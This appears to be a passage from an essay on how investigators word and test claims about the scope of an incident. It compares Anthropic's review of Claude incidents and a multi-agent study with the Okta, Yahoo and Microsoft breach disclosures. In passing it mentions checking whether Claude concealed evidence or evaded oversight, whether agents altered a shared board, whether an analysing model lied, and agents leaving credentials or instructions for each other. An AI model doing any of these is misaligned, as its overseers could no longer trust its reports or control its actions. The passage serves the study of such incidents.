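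Anthropic's main claim, that its scan "found no other cases of similar or worse severity," passes this test. But in the same assessment Anthropic writes that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions," and later that it "found no evidence" of attempts to evade oversight. Only the "found no evidence" claim is a statement of fact in the regulator's sense. The claim that Claude never attempted concealment is also too strong because it covers all four incidents, and Anthropic had not yet investigated the fourth in the same depth as the others.

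Wijk and colleagues prefer the phrase "cannot rule out", which they use for the possibilities that other models carried out a small part of the activity, that agents altered the message board, and that the model doing their analysis lied to them. These possibilities are probably not equally likely, but the phrase could describe a chance of one in 1,000 or one in three. It is more useful when they add an estimate, such as calling it "unlikely" that agents materially altered their copy of the board. Even then, "unlikely" means 20% to 45% on the intelligence scale, which is probably higher than they intended.

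A conventional breach notice is usually more confident. In 2023, an intruder got into the customer support system of Okta, whose software manages log-ins for other companies. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's security chief wrote, "Having finalized our investigation, we can confirm" that the intruder had accessed files associated with 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's customers (Bradbury, 2023).

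| | Anthropic | Wijk and colleagues | Bradbury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search frame | About 481 million transcripts of several kinds | One message board and about 1,300 transcripts | Logs of the support system |
| Period | No dates with the claim | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 | September 28 to October 17 |
| Method | A filter, then review by Claude | AI analysis with manual spot checks | Tracing an internet address to one account |
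| Test of completeness | Found the four known incidents again | Traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent | None |
| Exclusions | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

Bradbury's post also gives reasons to doubt its first paragraph. Okta's investigators failed to spot the intruder's downloads for 14 days because they were looking for the log entry that appears when someone opens a file through a support case. The intruder had gone straight to a tab that lists all files, which produces a different entry. On October 18 the investigators found that the logs also did not cover the intruder's final hours, and the next day they discovered more stolen files.

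Here is how Okta could have worded its notice. The test and the exclusions are imaginary, since Okta published neither.

> We searched the logs of our customer support system from September 28 to October 17, 2023, for activity by one stolen account. The intruder opened or downloaded files belonging to 134 customers. To test our search, our staff opened 34 files and ran six reports, using every route the system offers. We identified all 34 files correctly but misjudged the contents of all six reports. We therefore do not know whose details the intruder may have obtained from reports. We have not searched for activity by other accounts or before September 28. We will reopen the investigation if a customer finds misuse that our list does not explain.

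The overall success rate of 85% would have hidden the failure on reports. A notice telling customers that reports are still an open question lets them watch for suspicious emails in the meantime and will leave the company with less to retract, even if its lawyers object that the notice would alarm customers who turn out to be unaffected.

### How first statements have fared

On November 28, 25 days after the notice, Okta had to revise its account, telling customers that the intruder had also downloaded a report with names and email addresses. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that this affected nearly all of the company's support users, and Insurance Journal's *Okta Says Hackers Stole Data for All Customer Support Users* (2023) describes the scope as "far greater than the 1%" announced before. Okta explained that its staff had recreated the intruder's reports by hand and noticed that one stolen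 file was larger than their copy because the intruder had run the report without filters. The staff had therefore seen the record but misread it. The count of 134 may still have been right for the support files, but many readers had taken it as the full extent of the breach.

Outsiders had also noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The security company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta's staff suspected that 1Password itself had a malware or phishing problem. They disabled the stolen account 18 days later, after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them the intruder's IP address. When Okta closed the investigation, it said an outside firm had confirmed "no evidence of further malicious activity." Okta made the firm's report available to customers and partners, but did not explain in its public statement what the firm had searched or how well.

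Yahoo's first figures were much further off. In September 2016 it disclosed that intruders had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts in 2014. In December it disclosed a separate theft in August 2013, from more than one billion accounts. In October 2017 it raised its figure for the 2013 theft to three billion, every account it had at the time.

Microsoft had to withdraw its explanation of how hackers obtained one of its signing keys. In 2023, hackers linked to China used the stolen key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department. That September, Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a file saved when one of its systems crashed in 2021. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had never found such a file containing the key and still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained it.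 The Board criticized Microsoft for waiting until March 2024 to correct its public account. Without a date for the theft, investigators could not tell how long the hackers had been able to use the key.

These cases show that a company can announce a precise number or a plausible cause before testing either. They do not show how often first statements are wrong, because these cases became well known through the companies' corrections, and first statements that prove correct rarely make the news.

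### Acting while doubt remains

If further searching no longer raises the investigators' confidence, the owner can act as if the intruder had used everything within reach. This often costs less than the damage expected otherwise. Suppose the accounting office could remove the whole risk by spending $10,000 to rebuild every computer and replace every password, and a remaining intruder would do $400,000 of damage. At a 6.5% chance that one remains, the expected damage is $26,000, so the owner should rebuild. Rebuilding would save more than it costs, on average, at any chance above 2.5%.

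Yahoo's case shows the advantage of this approach. When it disclosed the 2013 theft in December 2016, it required password changes from all users who had not changed theirs since the theft, not just those it knew were affected. When Yahoo tripled its estimate of affected accounts ten months later, the additional users already had that protection, although it had come more than three years after the theft.

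Some of the stolen files contained session tokens, which let whoever holds them act as a user who has already logged in. The intruder used them to take over sessions at five customers. At first, Okta revoked only the tokens in the files it knew had been stolen. It did this on October 17, and again on October 19 when it found more. If it had started by revoking the tokens in every file that the stolen account could open, the second group would have been useless to the intruder two days earlier. More customers would have had to log in again, but that is a minor inconvenience by comparison.

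Responders should copy the records before rebuilding anything, since a rebuild destroys evidence. They should then install software from a trusted source rather than from a backup that may have been made after the intruder arrived. They should replace credentials only after that, and from a clean computer, because an intruder who is still present could copy the new ones. They should start with keys that can create other credentials, like Microsoft's signing key. For an AI developer, everything within reach also includes shared stores and outside accounts where one agent may have left credentials or instructions for another.

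None of this can recover copied data. After the owner of the accounting office changes the locks, the burglar may still have a copy of a client's tax file. If the investigators cannot rule that out, the owner should warn the client.

The final report should also list the findings that would reopen the case and name the person who will watch for them. At the accounting office, one such finding would be an attempt to use an old password, so the owner should disable the old passwords but keep logging attempts to use them. Others would be a client's report of fraud involving details from a tax file, a sign that the intruder was active before the earliest known date, or a test showing that the search misses a kind of action the investigators assumed it would catch.
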